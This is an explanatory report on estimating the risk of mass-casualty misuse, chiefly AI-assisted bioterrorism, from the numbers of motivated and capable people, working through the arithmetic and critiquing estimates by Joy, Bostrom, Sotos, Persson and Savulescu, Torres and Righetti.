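# Estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse from the number of motivated and capable people

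## What is the argument, and what does its arithmetic say?

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill people on a mass scale. Such attacks have been very rare, so there is little history from which to estimate the risk. A common substitute is to count how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many could, and how many fall into both groups. Most of the published work concerns biological attacks, and much of the recent work examines what happens when AI systems teach skills that used to take years of training.

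The argument starts from the premise that very few people want to kill thousands or millions of strangers, and very few have the skill and means to do it. Both groups are so small that, as long as the skill stays rare, probably nobody belongs to both. But skills spread, and each time a technology makes the act easier, the capable group grows while the motivated group stays the same size. Eventually the capable group will include a motivated person by chance alone. The conclusion is that catastrophe is likely from then on.

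*Dark Speculation* (2025) repeats an argument from the AI-risk analyst Holden Karnofsky that very few people both know how to cause a catastrophe and want to, and that AI could give the know-how to those who want to. The idea predates current AI systems. NDU Press (2018) described some non-state groups as clearly interested in weapons of mass destruction but mostly unable to get them, and warned that changes in technology could alter that. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, making a similar case about unskilled and disturbed individuals.

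As a formula, the argument is one line:

overlap = population × share motivated × share capable

The motive rate is the share of people who are motivated to carry out the attack. The capable population is the number who could carry it out if they tried, which equals the total population times the share who are capable. In a hypothetical example, if one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is motivated, there are 8,000 motivated people. The number who are also capable depends on how widely the skill has spread.

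| Share of people who are capable | Capable population | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 8 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8,000 |

The last column gives the expected number of people who are both motivated and capable. This number is an average, so it can be below one. If a hundred worlds had the rates in the first row, they would together contain about eight such people, and most of the worlds would contain none.

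The overlap reaches one person when the capable population equals one divided by the motive rate, here a million people. This number does not depend on world population. It would be 100 million if the motive rate were one in 100 million and 100,000 if the rate were one in 100,000, so an error in the motive rate changes it by the same factor. The overlap grows in proportion to the capable population, with no abrupt change at one, which is only a convenient reference point.

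Multiplying the two shares is valid only if the traits are independent, meaning that capable people are exactly as likely as everyone else to hold the motive. If 8,000 people in the world are motivated and 80,000 are capable, the number who are both could be anything from zero to 8,000, and assuming independence gives an expected 0.08. Multiplying the share of people who are motivated by the share of *motivated* people who are capable is correct whether or not the traits are independent, but nobody has measured the second share directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly does not multiply its conditional values for human survival, civilizational capacity and human agency, because it does not assume that they are independent.

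### From people to attempts, and from attempts to deaths

The overlap is the number of people who are both motivated and capable at one moment, not the number of attacks per year. Confusing the two can make an estimate wrong by orders of magnitude.

A Fortune magazine article (2017) illustrates the gap between potential and actual attackers. It compared a hypothetical pool of 60,000 potential jihadist attackers in the United States with the 25 homegrown jihadists who had carried out attacks there in the nearly 16 years since September 2001. Those 25 are about 0.04% of the pool over the whole period (the article's own percentage is roughly a hundred times too small), or about one person in 38,000 per year. The ratio is not a measurement, because the 60,000 is hypothetical, but using the pool size as a forecast of attacks would have greatly overestimated them.

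Converting between the share of people who hold the motive at a given moment and the share who acquire it each year requires knowing how long people keep it. If one person in a million holds the motive at any given moment, and people keep it for ten years on average, then one in ten million acquires it each year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a detailed estimate for lone actors and very small groups, uses a yearly motive rate. Its baseline figures run from about 0.01 to 0.3 per million people per year, depending on education, so they shouldn't be compared directly with a share of one in a million at a given moment.

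The word "attempt" needs a definition too. Righetti counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of effort. He estimates that 32% of those people would keep going for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years, with wide uncertainty (2% to 30% for the one-year figure). An analyst who counted only people willing to work at it for a year would therefore report a motive rate about twelve times lower, even though people's motives were the same.

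And most attempts may fail. With the yearly rate and the chance of success in place, and a number of deaths at the end, the formula becomes:

expected deaths per year = people in the overlap × attempts per person per year × chance of success × deaths per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors for AI-assisted attacks in general, except that it starts with the number of people or groups who carry out a given type of attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) merges the first two factors into the number of independent attempts per year. Righetti divides the same product into six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could succeed technically, the share who could also succeed outside a test setting, the yearly motive rate, the chance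 that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does.

Suppose, again for illustration, that eight people are both motivated and capable, that each has a 5% chance of making an attempt in a given year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that a success kills 100,000 people on average. The expected annual totals are then 0.4 attempts, 0.04 successes and 4,000 deaths. All of the deaths would fall in the years when an attempt succeeds, which is about one year in 25.

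One easy mistake with the longer product is to count an obstacle twice. If the capable population includes only people who could complete every step and escape detection, the chance of success must not be reduced again for those obstacles. Righetti puts most of the difficulty into the capable population, while Murray and colleagues put it into the chance of success. Either approach works, but using a number from one model in the other will mislead.

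The other mistake is to multiply average pass rates. Suppose half of those who try are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 10% chance at each. The average pass rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% pass both stages, because most of those who pass the first are skilled. Anterola and colleagues avoid this mistake in principle by defining each stage's probability as conditional on success at all earlier stages, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability and the stages need not be independent. In practice, as they acknowledge, their model neglects correlation between stages and does not vary the stage probabilities with the type of attacker.

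### From an expected count to a probability

An expected count of 0.04 successes a year is not quite a 4% chance of a success, and an expected count of 8 is plainly not an 800% chance. Write λ (the Greek letter lambda) for the expected number of successes over some stated period. If the events are independent of one another, the probability of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ)

where e is the constant 2.718. The formula comes from asking for the chance that nothing happens. If each of n people independently has a small probability p of succeeding, then the chance that none does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which is very close to e^(−np), and np is just λ. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, builds his whole model from this step. He takes E actors who could each end civilization, gives each the same yearly probability P of doing so, and gets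 (1 − P)^(Ey) as the chance that civilization lasts y years.

When the expected number of successes, λ, is 0.08, the probability of at least one success is 7.7%. For λ = 1 it is 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of none, and for λ = 8 it is 99.97%. When λ is well below one, it nearly equals the probability, so confusing the two does little harm. When λ is far above one, the probability is so close to 100% that it can barely rise further. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses this limit to argue that if 3,000 morally unconstrained biologists already gave a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a murderous superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. That holds when a single event ends civilization, but when events can recur, the expected numbers of events and deaths keep rising after the probability levels off.

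The same conversion works for people. An expected overlap of one means a 63% chance that at least one person is both motivated and capable, but the chance of a catastrophe is a good deal lower. In the example above, where the expected overlap is eight, it is nearly certain that at least one such person exists, yet at 0.04 successes a year the chance of a successful attack is 3.9% in any one year and 33% over a decade. Sotos shows that the median wait for the first event is about 0.7 divided by the yearly rate, or about 17 years here. The argument's conclusion that catastrophe "becomes likely" is therefore meaningless without a stated period.

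The formula can also be used to put an upper bound on the past rate of successful attacks. If the expected number of successes, λ, is 3, the chance of seeing none is only 5%, so thirty years without a success would be strong evidence that the rate over that period was no higher than 0.1 a year. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound of this kind. But that bound covers years in which few people were capable, and the argument concerns a growing number of capable people.

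### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculations so far treat uncertain rates as known. Righetti grades the evidence behind each of his factors, and gives a high grade to the number of people with the relevant education and money but a low one to both the share who could succeed technically and the yearly motive rate. The argument's two shares are therefore among the worst-measured parts of the product. This uncertainty also changes the estimated probability. If λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 16, its average is about 8, which would suggest near-certainty, but the probability of at least one event is only about 50%, because half the time the low value is the true one. Sotos remarks that a spread of values around the average P shortens civilization's expected survival. That is right when the spread reflects real differences between actors, but uncertainty about a rate they all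 share lengthens expected survival.

The argument next assumes that motive and capability are independent, and the crossing point depends directly on this assumption. The relative motive rate is how common the motive is among capable people divided by how common it is in the whole population. It equals one when the traits are independent, in which case a million capable people give an expected overlap of one. If the relative rate were a tenth, it would take ten million capable people to reach that overlap, and if it were ten, it would take 100,000.

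Converting λ to a probability relies on a different independence assumption, that attackers act independently of one another. Sotos states this as a condition of his model, and Anterola and colleagues include it in their definition of an attempt. The assumption fails when people imitate or recruit one another. Clustered attempts can make both decades with no attacks and decades with several attacks more common without changing the expected count.

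The formula also assumes a fixed division between people who can cause a catastrophe and people who can't. Sotos counts only actors who can do everything required, and treats their number as depending on the balance between offence and defence, so better defences reduce it. His basic model holds that number constant, which he concedes is unlikely in a real civilization. If the number of capable actors grew by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

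Finally, the argument assumes that capability spreads while motives and defences stay the same. Tentative evidence from cybersecurity suggests that AI can change several factors at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to the work of Murray and colleagues, modelled nine attack scenarios with the same four factors: the number of actors, their attempts, their success and the damage per attack. Estimated risk rose with AI in seven scenarios, and all four factors contributed, with none playing the key role. These results may not carry over to mass killings, which are much rarer than cyberattacks. On terrorism, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it a realistic possibility, with low confidence, that AI-enabled coordination would raise the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity together. In Righetti's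 scenario of strong AI assistance, the motivated population grows along with the capable one. The share who would try in a given year doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and from about 0.01 to 0.02 among the least trained group, but stays at about 0.3 among biologists with laboratory doctorates.

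## Who has made the argument, and what did each version assume?

Writers have made the argument for at least 25 years, mostly without numbers. Bill Joy, co-founder and then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). The essay warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within the reach of individuals and small groups. Nuclear weapons had stayed with states, but the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare raw materials, so knowledge alone would be enough. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected self-replication to amplify it. He hoped societies would give up the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up its biological weapons programme.

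Joy's claim depends on knowledge being the only barrier. If hands-on skill, money and persistence matter too, far fewer people are capable of catastrophic misuse than can find and understand the instructions. He also assumed that "extreme individuals" exist and would use the power once they had it.

The British astronomer Martin Rees made a similar claim in his book *Our Final Century* (2003) and backed it with a public bet. In a passage that the philosopher John Harris quotes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Rees wrote that a single person could cause millions of deaths by one secret act, and that someone "merely incompetent rather than malign" could also cause a disaster. Accidents need no motive, so they change the calculation. If a million people can cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so by mistake, the expected number is one catastrophe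 a year, even if none of them wishes anyone harm. Neither a low rate of motive nor screening for malice would reduce that number.

### A small minority in a large population

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu turned the same worry into an argument for changing human nature. Harris quotes their five steps:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
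2. Scientific progress lets small groups, and even individuals, harm millions of people. Cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that improve thinking, would speed this up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want such harm, a population as large as the world's is bound to include some of them.
4. Nobody can yet improve human morality enough to remove the danger, and nobody is likely to be able to soon.
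5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse" until effective moral enhancement arrives.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu restate the case and call for research into "moral bioenhancement", the use of genetic or other biological methods to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. They had argued in 2008 that if such methods ever became safe and effective, everyone should have to use them.

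Persson and Savulescu's version assumes most in its third step. A large population makes it nearly certain that some people want mass death. But the step refers to people who want to use weapons "in their possession", so it needs people who are both motivated and capable, and population size alone doesn't guarantee that any exist. In the earlier example, a world with 8,000 motivated people and 80,000 capable ones had an expected overlap of 0.08. The step becomes plausible only if the capable population is very large, and the 2011 paper says that "perhaps millions" of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. The argument depends mostly on that forecast, which they support with a list of technologies and a reference to Rees's book, but not with a count.

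Harris objects most strongly to the first step. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people in a few minutes, and had argued that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris responds that a passenger helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009, and that vaccination takes moments per person and has saved millions. Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues are possible only when many lives are already in danger and someone happens to be in a position to help, whereas opportunities to kill are always present. They also point out that the vaccination campaign Harris praises took ten years and had to reach every country.

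They have the stronger argument as far as individuals are concerned. But an estimate of catastrophic risk requires the share of attempts that the available defences would stop, which is more specific than a general comparison of harming and helping. Neither side gives a figure for that share.

Harris's objection to the remedy is stronger. Persson and Savulescu wrote that it is enough for "very few of us" to be malevolent, and that moral enhancement must therefore extend to everyone. Yet they claimed only that enhancement could reduce malevolence. If a single malevolent person is enough for disaster, a treatment that leaves some people malevolent may not remove most of the risk. It would also do nothing about the incompetent people Rees includes. Persson and Savulescu accept the point about incompetence, but reply that they call moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger, not sufficient.

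Harris also reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, which would allow deaths that faster science could have prevented. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral enhancement may depend on the scientific progress that cognitive enhancement would speed up. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that the proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny proposing such a delay. They want cognitive enhancement and faster science, with some of that science going into moral bioenhancement.

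The remaining disagreement is about values. Harris writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, and he thinks that people who cannot choose to do wrong have lost something essential. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer Harris's objections to their imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the morally atrocious ones. They argue that this would leave extensive freedom intact and that preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of freedom it does cause. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it removes the possibility of choosing to be good. Better evidence about the number of dangerous people wouldn't settle this disagreement, though it would show how much safety people could gain by giving up that freedom.

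### A model with two numbers

Sotos, a physician, used a calculation in place of the claim that there are "bound to be some" people who would cause a catastrophe. He wanted to estimate how long technical civilizations last, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that can communicate across interstellar space. His two inputs are E, the number of actors (individuals, coalitions or states) with the technology to end civilization, and P, each actor's yearly chance of doing so. He assumed that the technology never fails, so its first use ends civilization. "Ending" means that the civilization can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which could happen well short of extinction.

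The chance that civilization lasts y years, (1 − P)^(Ey), is very close to e^(−EPy) when P is small. The average lifetime is the sum of these survival probabilities over all future years, which is the area under the curve:

expected lifetime = ∫₀^∞ e^(−EPy) dy = 1 / (E × P)

Sotos derives the same expression by imagining civilizations that arise at a constant rate and counting how many exist at once. He proves that 1/(EP) is an upper limit on the average lifetime. The median lifetime is shorter, at about 0.7/(EP), because a few civilizations last a very long time and pull the average up.

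| Capable actors (E) | Chance of use per actor per year (P) | Average lifetime | Median lifetime | Time until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035 | 1,430 years | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 years | 700 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 56 years | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 years | 700 years | 10 years |

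Sotos discusses the cases with two, 10,000 and a million actors. In the first case, the actors are the leaders of the United States and Russia, and 0.00035 is the highest yearly chance per leader that still gives a median of 1,000 years. He uses the case with 10,000 actors to illustrate what a few innovations in biotechnology could bring about. He suggests comparing the ten years until a 1% risk in that case with the time needed to develop a defence.

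The 180,000 comes from his attempt to measure E. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers from 2008 to 2015 indexed under "genetic techniques". He found about 585,000 papers with 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. Combining that count with P = 1 in 10 million is an illustration, and 180,000 is probably far too large a value for E. E should include only actors who can complete every step, while the count covers a pool from which such people might come. Sotos concedes that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms today.

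The other input, P, is not based on any data. Sotos plots results for values of P between one in a hundred and one in a billion, and calls the lowest value optimistic. P also covers more than motive, since he includes stupidity, ineptitude and unsafe design among the reasons for use. Righetti's later baseline for biologists with laboratory doctorates is about 0.3 attempts per million people per year, three times the one in 10 million that Sotos uses for his 10,000 actors. Sotos's choice looks reasonable by comparison, but Righetti's rate is itself weakly supported, and it counts attempts, most of which fail.

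Because P describes people who are already capable, the model's calculation doesn't require motive and capability to be independent. But anyone who uses a rate from the general population for P is assuming that they are.

Sotos considers the objection that a defence would soon appear and bring E down to zero. He replies that attacks could come in many varieties, each requiring its own defence. A defence must also reach the whole population in time, which requires governments to decide quickly and correctly. These are reasons to expect periods of danger. But they don't justify holding E and P constant for tens of thousands of years, as he does when he calculates that, with a million actors at one in a billion each, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would survive for 56,000 years. His figures for the first few decades depend much less on that assumption.

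Estimates of survival time can depend heavily on whether they run to the end of civilization or to extinction. Sotos describes an earlier calculation, made by J. Cooper in 2013, that assumed 10 billion people, population growth of 2% a year, and a one-in-10-million chance per person per year of an attack that kills about half of everyone. Cooper found an average of 8,000 years before extinction. But those inputs imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, so civilization would end almost immediately by Sotos's measure. Most of the 8,000 years must therefore describe a tiny remnant that lasts a long time because it is too small to produce attacks often.

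### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if everybody were capable of catastrophic misuse. He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb requires material that is very hard and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which Szilard discovers that anybody can make a bomb at home from common objects.

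Bostrom argues that secrecy would fail in that world because other scientists would make the same discovery, and closing physics departments would only make people wonder why. Confiscating the ingredients would take too long. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, with harsh punishment for anyone who owns the forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars. He argues that humanity was lucky, because nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make, and that some future invention may turn out to be easy to make.

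He calls the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He reasons that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of being willing to do such a thing, so by the law of large numbers, if enough people have the means, many will almost certainly do it. They needn't cooperate or even know of one another, because several hundred people who each destroy one city would devastate civilization.

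The thought experiment works even if the motive rate is very low. Bostrom later calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people today, but if 400 destroyed cities would be enough, one in 20 million would do. The relative motive rate doesn't matter, since everybody is capable. The argument is strongest in this case, but this case also differs most from a world in which skills have spread only partway.

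Bostrom accounts for part of that difference by assuming that the harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilization. He thinks most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small bomb, but that civilization would probably last only a few years if the same effort could kill billions. His evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. These two cases show that some groups able to sustain a long project have the motive, but they are little help in estimating how many five-person teams would form, stay together for a year and succeed.

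Bostrom generalizes from these examples to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

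### Why policing and world governance, and what critics say

Bostrom arrives at his remedies by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research. He also argues that deterrence fails against people who accept any harm to themselves.

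He also expects little from making people less malevolent, which was Persson and Savulescu's hope. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from easy destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, and therefore how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed is more than half the old total but no more than the whole of it. That range spans a factor of two, or about 5% of the probability.

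This is consistent with the basic formula, in which halving the number of motivated people halves the expected number of attacks. Halving the motive rate also roughly halves the chance of at least one attack when skills are rare and the expected number is far below one, but it changes that chance little once skills are so widespread that attackers are plentiful. Bostrom is describing the second situation, and he accepts that changing or screening for motives would help more while a new technology is still confined to a few laboratories.

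Bostrom's remaining option is to stop people in the act, through preventive policing that would need to catch nearly everyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which every person wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious activity, and officers step in. Policing would also require global governance, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone exposed. He argues that neither can wait until the danger is obvious, since a surveillance system would take years to build while a dangerous discovery could spread in days.

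The policing would have to be very accurate. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the system would have to catch every plotter and wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000 to meet even that ratio. In a world of 8 billion people, a system that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would lock up 80 million innocent people to catch 8,000 plotters.

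The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018). He doubts the premise that technology is pushing the world towards easy destruction by individuals, and warns that relying too heavily on governance is dangerous. The first objection matters more for estimating risk. Bostrom shows what would follow if mass destruction became easy, but a thought experiment cannot show that it is becoming easier, and defensive technology might improve just as fast.

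Bostrom makes much of the case against the remedy himself. Surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad ideology took it over, the result might be irreversible. He compares a surveillance system kept on standby to "turnkey totalitarianism", and doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the danger. His argument is a reason to favour these powers, but how strong a reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which he doesn't estimate.

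### Where the motive comes from

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extrapolated from current trends to estimate that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information they needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. He counted people who already had the training and assumed that what they lacked was information. This is a more modest claim than Joy's, which was that knowledge alone would be enough for anyone. As evidence of motive, Esvelt cited historical cases, especially Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included a trained virologist.

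Bostrom's figure of one motivated person in a million doesn't imply an alarming overlap on its own. If 50,000 people are capable and motive is equally rare among them, the expected number who are both is 0.05. For that number to reach one, one in 50,000 capable people would have to be motivated, which is twenty times Bostrom's rate. A cult with a virologist proves that the combination can occur, but estimating its rate would require knowing how many virologists there were over the same decades and how many of them wanted anything similar.

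None of these writers estimated the motive rate from data. Joy and Rees assumed that dangerous individuals exist, and Persson and Savulescu inferred their existence from the size of the population. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of that debate, quotes the philosopher DeGrazia making a similar claim about "a small number of individuals", also without a rate. Cooper and Sotos assumed the numbers in their models, and Bostrom judged a rate of one in a million to be plausible. Dario Amodei's more recent version depends on whether skilled people are less likely than others to have the motive, which most of the earlier versions leave out.

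Bostrom's and Sotos's figures are compatible. Bostrom's is a share of people at a given moment and Sotos's is a chance of action per year, so comparing them requires a guess about how often motivated people act. If one in a million capable people is motivated and a tenth of those act in any given year, the yearly chance per capable person is one in 10 million, the value Sotos used for his 10,000 actors. But both figures are assumed, so both could be wrong even though they agree. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, the median lifetime with 10,000 actors would rise from 700 years to 70,000, and if it were a hundred times higher, it would fall to seven.

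## How many people want to cause mass death?

The number depends mostly on what counts as wanting to cause mass death. Righetti distinguishes people who say in a survey that a pandemic would be a good thing, people who would press a button to start one, and people who would take real steps towards one on their own initiative. His median estimates for the United States are that about 330,000 adults hold beliefs whose extreme version could justify mass death, about 27,000 hold the extreme version, and someone makes a serious attempt about once every ten years.

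The formula should count only people who would make an attempt, so Righetti requires a month of sustained effort. Pressing a button to cause mass death takes no work, carries no risk of arrest and leaves no time for second thoughts, so many people who might press one would never start a project that takes months and will probably fail.

A second problem with the button test is that it counts only people who would cause human extinction, while an attack can kill millions without threatening extinction. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a world in which every citizen has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. Anyone who chose to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres thinks this excludes North Korea and al-Qaeda, which want to change humanity rather than destroy it. The test also leaves out people who would work for years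 to kill a million strangers and expect to survive.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) classifies people by their aims as well as their motives. The four aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. An estimate of the risk of catastrophic misuse has to include people with any of these aims.

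### Who might press the button

Torres sorted the people who might press the button by motive in two papers from 2018, which the essay *who shapes global risk* summarises. Four of the types are human:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world is about to end and want to help it along. James Ellison, who led a far-right militia in the United States, thought that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war.
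- Misguided moral actors want to end suffering by ending life. Most are negative utilitarians, who hold that only the prevention of suffering matters.
- Radical ecoterrorists think the Earth would be better off without people. The Gaia Liberation Front gave human extinction as its mission.
- Idiosyncratic actors have personal grievances or a private mixture of ideas. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

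The other two types, hostile superintelligent machines and hostile extraterrestrials, don't affect a count of people.

The typology shows where to look for people motivated to cause mass death, but not how many there are. Torres suggested in 2016 that the idiosyncratic type may have the most potential members. If so, counting the followers of dangerous ideologies will miss many of these people.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) reason from the size of the world's population, as Persson and Savulescu do, and expect at least a handful of people to want to exterminate humanity. Taken literally, a handful is about one person in a billion, a thousand times fewer than Bostrom's one in a million, although Bostrom was counting the wider group of people willing to destroy civilization. They also expect groups with this aim to be much rarer than individuals, because the members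 of a group usually have to share an ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. The motive rate for individuals therefore overstates the danger from any attack that needs a team.

### What three cases prove

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group that wanted mass death. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the coming apocalypse. The cult sought nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

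Writers disagree about whether Aum wanted human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) states that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause it. But *who shapes global risk* describes interviews with members in and out of prison by the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer, who concluded that they had expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and had hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. Members had reasons to play down the cult's aims after the attack, and may not have known everything its leaders intended. The dispute matters little for estimating the share of people who want to cause mass death, because either way Aum is a single case of an organised group that wanted to kill on a large scale. A single case can't give a rate, and counting it as one attempt leaves out how many people took part.

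Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor in the United States, began sending mail bombs in 1978 because he wanted to bring down industrial society. His case shows that a capable person acting alone can hold such an aim for many years. Kallenborn and Ackerman place him among those who would be content to destroy civilization, so he might not have pressed Torres's button, even though the collapse of industrial society would kill a vast number of people. Righetti reports a suggestion that Kaczynski might have turned to pathogens if modern biology had been more accessible at the time. Nobody can check that, and because mail bombs are aimed at chosen recipients, it is unclear whether he would have killed at random.

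The third case is Guy Edward Bartkus, who in 2025 detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Mind Matters' *IVF Clinic Bomber Infected by Anti-Humanism* (2025), an opinion piece, quotes media reports that he was a "pro-mortalist", who thinks death is preferable to life, or an "anti-natalist", who thinks nobody else should be born. Kallenborn and Ackerman had written two years earlier that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted the strong form of negative utilitarianism, and Bartkus seems to have come close. The bombing shows that someone with such beliefs may be willing to kill and die for them, but not that he wanted to kill thousands. He may have chosen a bomb because he only wanted to attack the clinic, an obvious target for someone who objects to births, or because he wasn't capable of a deadlier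 attack.

The same ambiguity affects most attempts to infer a motive from a crime, even when the perpetrators have stated their beliefs. The essay also cites the scholar Justin Meggitt, who warns that labelling groups "apocalyptic" produces false positives, because groups such as ISIS adjust their apocalyptic language to suit recruitment and bargaining.

### Four ways to estimate the rate

Righetti estimates the number of serious attempts per million people per year from four kinds of evidence.

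| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past pursuit of unconventional weapons | About 0.01, for science and engineering graduates | Roughly right, with errors in both directions |
| Other rare violence | About 0.1 (but roughly 0.0025 from the same data in his appendix) | Similar in frequency to plots to assassinate US presidents |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
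| Forecasts for science and engineering graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Forecasts for biologists with laboratory doctorates | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

The first estimate uses a database of attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti counts 13 relevant biological cases between 1993 and 2024. He could find the education of only about half the people involved. At least half of those had a degree, so he attributes 6.5 cases to graduates. Dividing this by 21 million graduates and 30 years gives about 0.01 cases per million graduates per year. Including people who would never have wanted to start an epidemic makes the figure too high, while missing undiscovered plots makes it too low. Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel.

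Righetti checks this against two smaller sets of cases. For the first, the researcher Rose Hadshar went through organisations that had sought unconventional weapons and judged whether each would have tried to cause a pandemic if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum, and six possible ones between 1970 and 2024, and expected about 2.5 real ones among them. That gives about 0.002 per million. For the second, Righetti looked at 15 individuals described by Torres and judged that about three were close enough to count. From these he guesses that between 0.5 and three graduates would pursue such an attack in 20 years, or 0.001 to 0.007 per million.

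These counts are so small that chance affects them heavily. If two cases occur in a period, the true average could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 7.2. This thirtyfold range doesn't include uncertainty about which cases to count.

For the second estimate, Righetti assumes that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as common as plots to assassinate US presidents, of which 32 are known since the Second World War. The main text of his report gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year), or about 0.1 per million. This is more than thirty times too high. An average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years comes to about 14 billion person-years, so the rate is roughly 0.0025 per million, or one plot per 400 million, which is the figure in his appendix.

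Righetti's other comparisons support the same conclusion. There were 845 mass shootings in the United States between 1976 and 2018, or about 0.08 per million adults per year. He thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer, which would put it below 0.008. A rate of 0.1 would make it more common than mass shootings. Airline pilots deliberately crash at a rate of about 0.3 per million pilots per year, but this is a very loose upper bound because a crash takes minutes and doesn't require a month of preparation.

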